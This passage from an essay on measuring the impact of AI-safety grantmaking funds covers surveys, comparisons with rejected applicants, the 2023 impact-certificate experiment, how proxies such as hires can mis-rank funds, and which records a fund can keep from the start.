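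A fund can look up its grantees online, though it can't search their tax records. It should also look up rejected applicants, because many grantees were already determined to work on AI safety and would have done so without the grant. Spending 15 minutes on each of 820 grantees and 820 rejected applicants would take 410 hours. Evaluators can count later funding just as easily, but funders read each other's opinions, so a second grant may only repeat the first funder's mistake.

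Surveys measure what people believe helped them. In a 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, 64% of respondents said the EA Forum had influenced their career plans and 2% said EA Funds had. Anyone can read the forum but few people receive a grant, so the difference doesn't show that EA Funds was ineffective. If about 2% of respondents had received a grant, every grant might have mattered a great deal. To judge a fund with a survey, researchers would have to question its grantees and its rejected applicants separately.

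Open Philanthropy surveyed up to 217 people whom it and its advisers considered promising, most of them working to improve the long-term future. Before mentioning any particular organisation, it asked what had increased their impact, which made respondents less likely to name a programme out of politeness. But it chose people their funder already considered successful, and a survey like this can't show how many people a programme failed to help or persuaded to give up a better career.

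### Paying for results with impact certificates

A funder can also wait until a project has finished and pay for what it achieved. One way to do this is through impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy the shares to finance the work, and a funder who later decides the work was valuable buys the shares from them. This gives investors a reason to look for good projects, and the purchase price is the funder's estimate of what each project was worth.

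In 2023 Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets tested this on 18 small forecasting-related projects, in which investors put $33,220. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered the median valuation. At those prices only one project made a profit. It was a lecturer's classes on reasoning at the University of Maryland, which turned a $300 investment into $7,500. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised the offers for two other projects. They judged the 18 projects to be worth between $21,125 and $31,125, or 64 to 94 cents per dollar invested.

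Few small funders have such a direct estimate of value for money, but this one depended on five judges who disagreed enormously. One thought a project on investigative journalism in India deserved $50,000, while the judges' median was $1,000. Investors also ignored a news site about forecasts, which its founder wouldn't sell cheaply. He built it with his own money, and the judges would have paid $6,000 for it, more than for all but one of the 18. For one project, Chen was an investor, a judge and a buyer, a conflict of interest that Alexander decided to tolerate in a trial.

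Alexander rated the experiment 4 out of 10. Manifund, which ran the market, rated its own 2023 work on certificates 7 out of 10, having completed two rounds and started three more. The LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among five possible buyers for the 2024 round. By 2026 Chen still thought such markets were the best way to coordinate a lot of philanthropy, but had concluded that small ones weren't worth the trouble. When he proposed a conference session on them, nobody signed up. Manifund now plans to publish estimates of impact in imaginary dollars instead, starting with comparisons of whole funds.

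Certificates have a further weakness for work on existential risk: an investor can lose only what they paid, even if the project does far more harm than that. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $2 million of damage. On average it does harm, but a share that costs $100,000 and could sell for $1 million is still a good investment. To remove this incentive, the buyer would have to promise not to pay for projects that were dangerous when they started, even if they turned out well, and investors would have to believe the promise.

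### What nobody can observe

None of these methods measures a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a fund reduced that chance from 10% to 9.9%. Its work would prevent a catastrophe in only one of 1,000 possible futures, and even then people would probably never know it had.

Evaluators therefore measure things they hope are connected with lower risk, such as papers, hires or experts' ratings. These proxies can rank funds in the wrong order. Suppose ten of fund A's grantees and all three of fund B's get jobs at AI companies. Six of A's ten work on safety, and each does one unit of good. The other four help to make models more powerful before anyone can control them, and each does two units of harm. B's three all work on safety, and each also does one unit of good. Fund A ranks higher by number of hires, but its ten do two units of net harm, while B's three do three units of good.

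| | Hires | Good done | Harm done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 10 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Fund B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A looks more than three times as good as B when judged by hires. An evaluator who knew which team each person had joined would compare them better, but two careful evaluators might still rank them differently because people in the field disagree about which research is dangerous.

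Counting papers can also understate what a fund achieved. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme awards €50,000–175,000 for risky research and draws lots among the proposals that its jury considers fundable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation in which about a quarter of grantees said their projects had missed their original aims. Some of those projects still produced new methods or collaborations, or changed the researchers' later proposals. A count of papers and citations would not have captured most of these benefits.

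Expert ratings can take all of this into account, but they depend on the experts' beliefs. Alexander estimated the value of the Maryland classes at $100,000 by guessing how many students would join his community and how much good each would do. The judges valued them at $7,500. He noticed that his method made teaching people about the movement look far better than any other kind of grant, and couldn't tell whether it really was better or he had overestimated how many students would stay involved.

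Proxies are more reliable for detecting failure than success. If a project published nothing, trained nobody and influenced no decision, it probably didn't reduce any risk. A fund could reasonably claim success if its grantees did better than similar rejected applicants on several measures with different flaws, including ratings from experts who had doubted the work. That evidence still wouldn't show whether the whole field is working on the right problems.

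### Privacy, staff time and risk

Funds have three practical reasons for not doing more of this. The first is that a public verdict can hurt a grantee, which is partly why Sempere withheld most of his verdicts. To reduce this risk, a fund can let a reviewer read everything in confidence and publish only totals for groups large enough that no individual can be identified. It can also ask applicants for consent on the application form. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it similarly passed applications to Lightcone Commons only if the applicants had agreed to let other funders see them.

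Staff time is a harder constraint. Habryka expected to check past LTFF grants only when the same people reapplied. But people who did badly or left the field are less likely to apply again, so the fund would mostly see its successes. He also considered employing someone half-time to follow up. At $50,000 a year, that would have been about 1% of the fund's spending in its busiest years. A forum user suggested an automatic form that shows grantees their original plans and asks how things went, with a person checking a random few. The form would cost very little, though grantees may still exaggerate.

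Some people also worry that measuring results will make managers choose safe projects, and it probably will if the fund judges managers grant by grant. *Scientific Grant Funding*, which argues for randomised trials of grant programmes, treats the failure of individual projects as part of an effective programme. The Austrian fund tells applicants beforehand that it accepts failure, and most applicants thought their research might well not succeed as planned. Other funds can tell applicants the same and judge each manager on all their grants together, including whether any did exceptionally well.

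### The records to keep from the first day

Most of these studies become impossible if a fund doesn't record its opinions before it knows the results. The following would be enough for all of them except impact certificates:

| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | The proposal, the amount, contact details, and permission to follow up and share in confidence | To find rejected applicants later |
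| Before discussion | Each manager's name and score | To compare managers and find borderline cases |
| At the decision | The result, the bar that day, any conflict of interest, and whether the fund drew lots | To compare similar applicants |
| At the decision, for grants and near misses | What would count as a success and as a hit, two dated forecasts, and the chance that someone else would pay | To stop the fund redefining success afterwards |
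| Two years later, for the same group | What the applicant did, who else paid, where they work, and a score from someone who didn't recommend the grant | To estimate the difference the grant made |

For a fund the size of the LTFF in 2023, this means about 900 applications a year, of which roughly 300 would be grants or near misses. At five minutes per application, plus 70 minutes more for each of those 300, the work would take about 425 hours a year. The LTFF's managers were already behind, so they would have needed an assistant for about eleven weeks a year.
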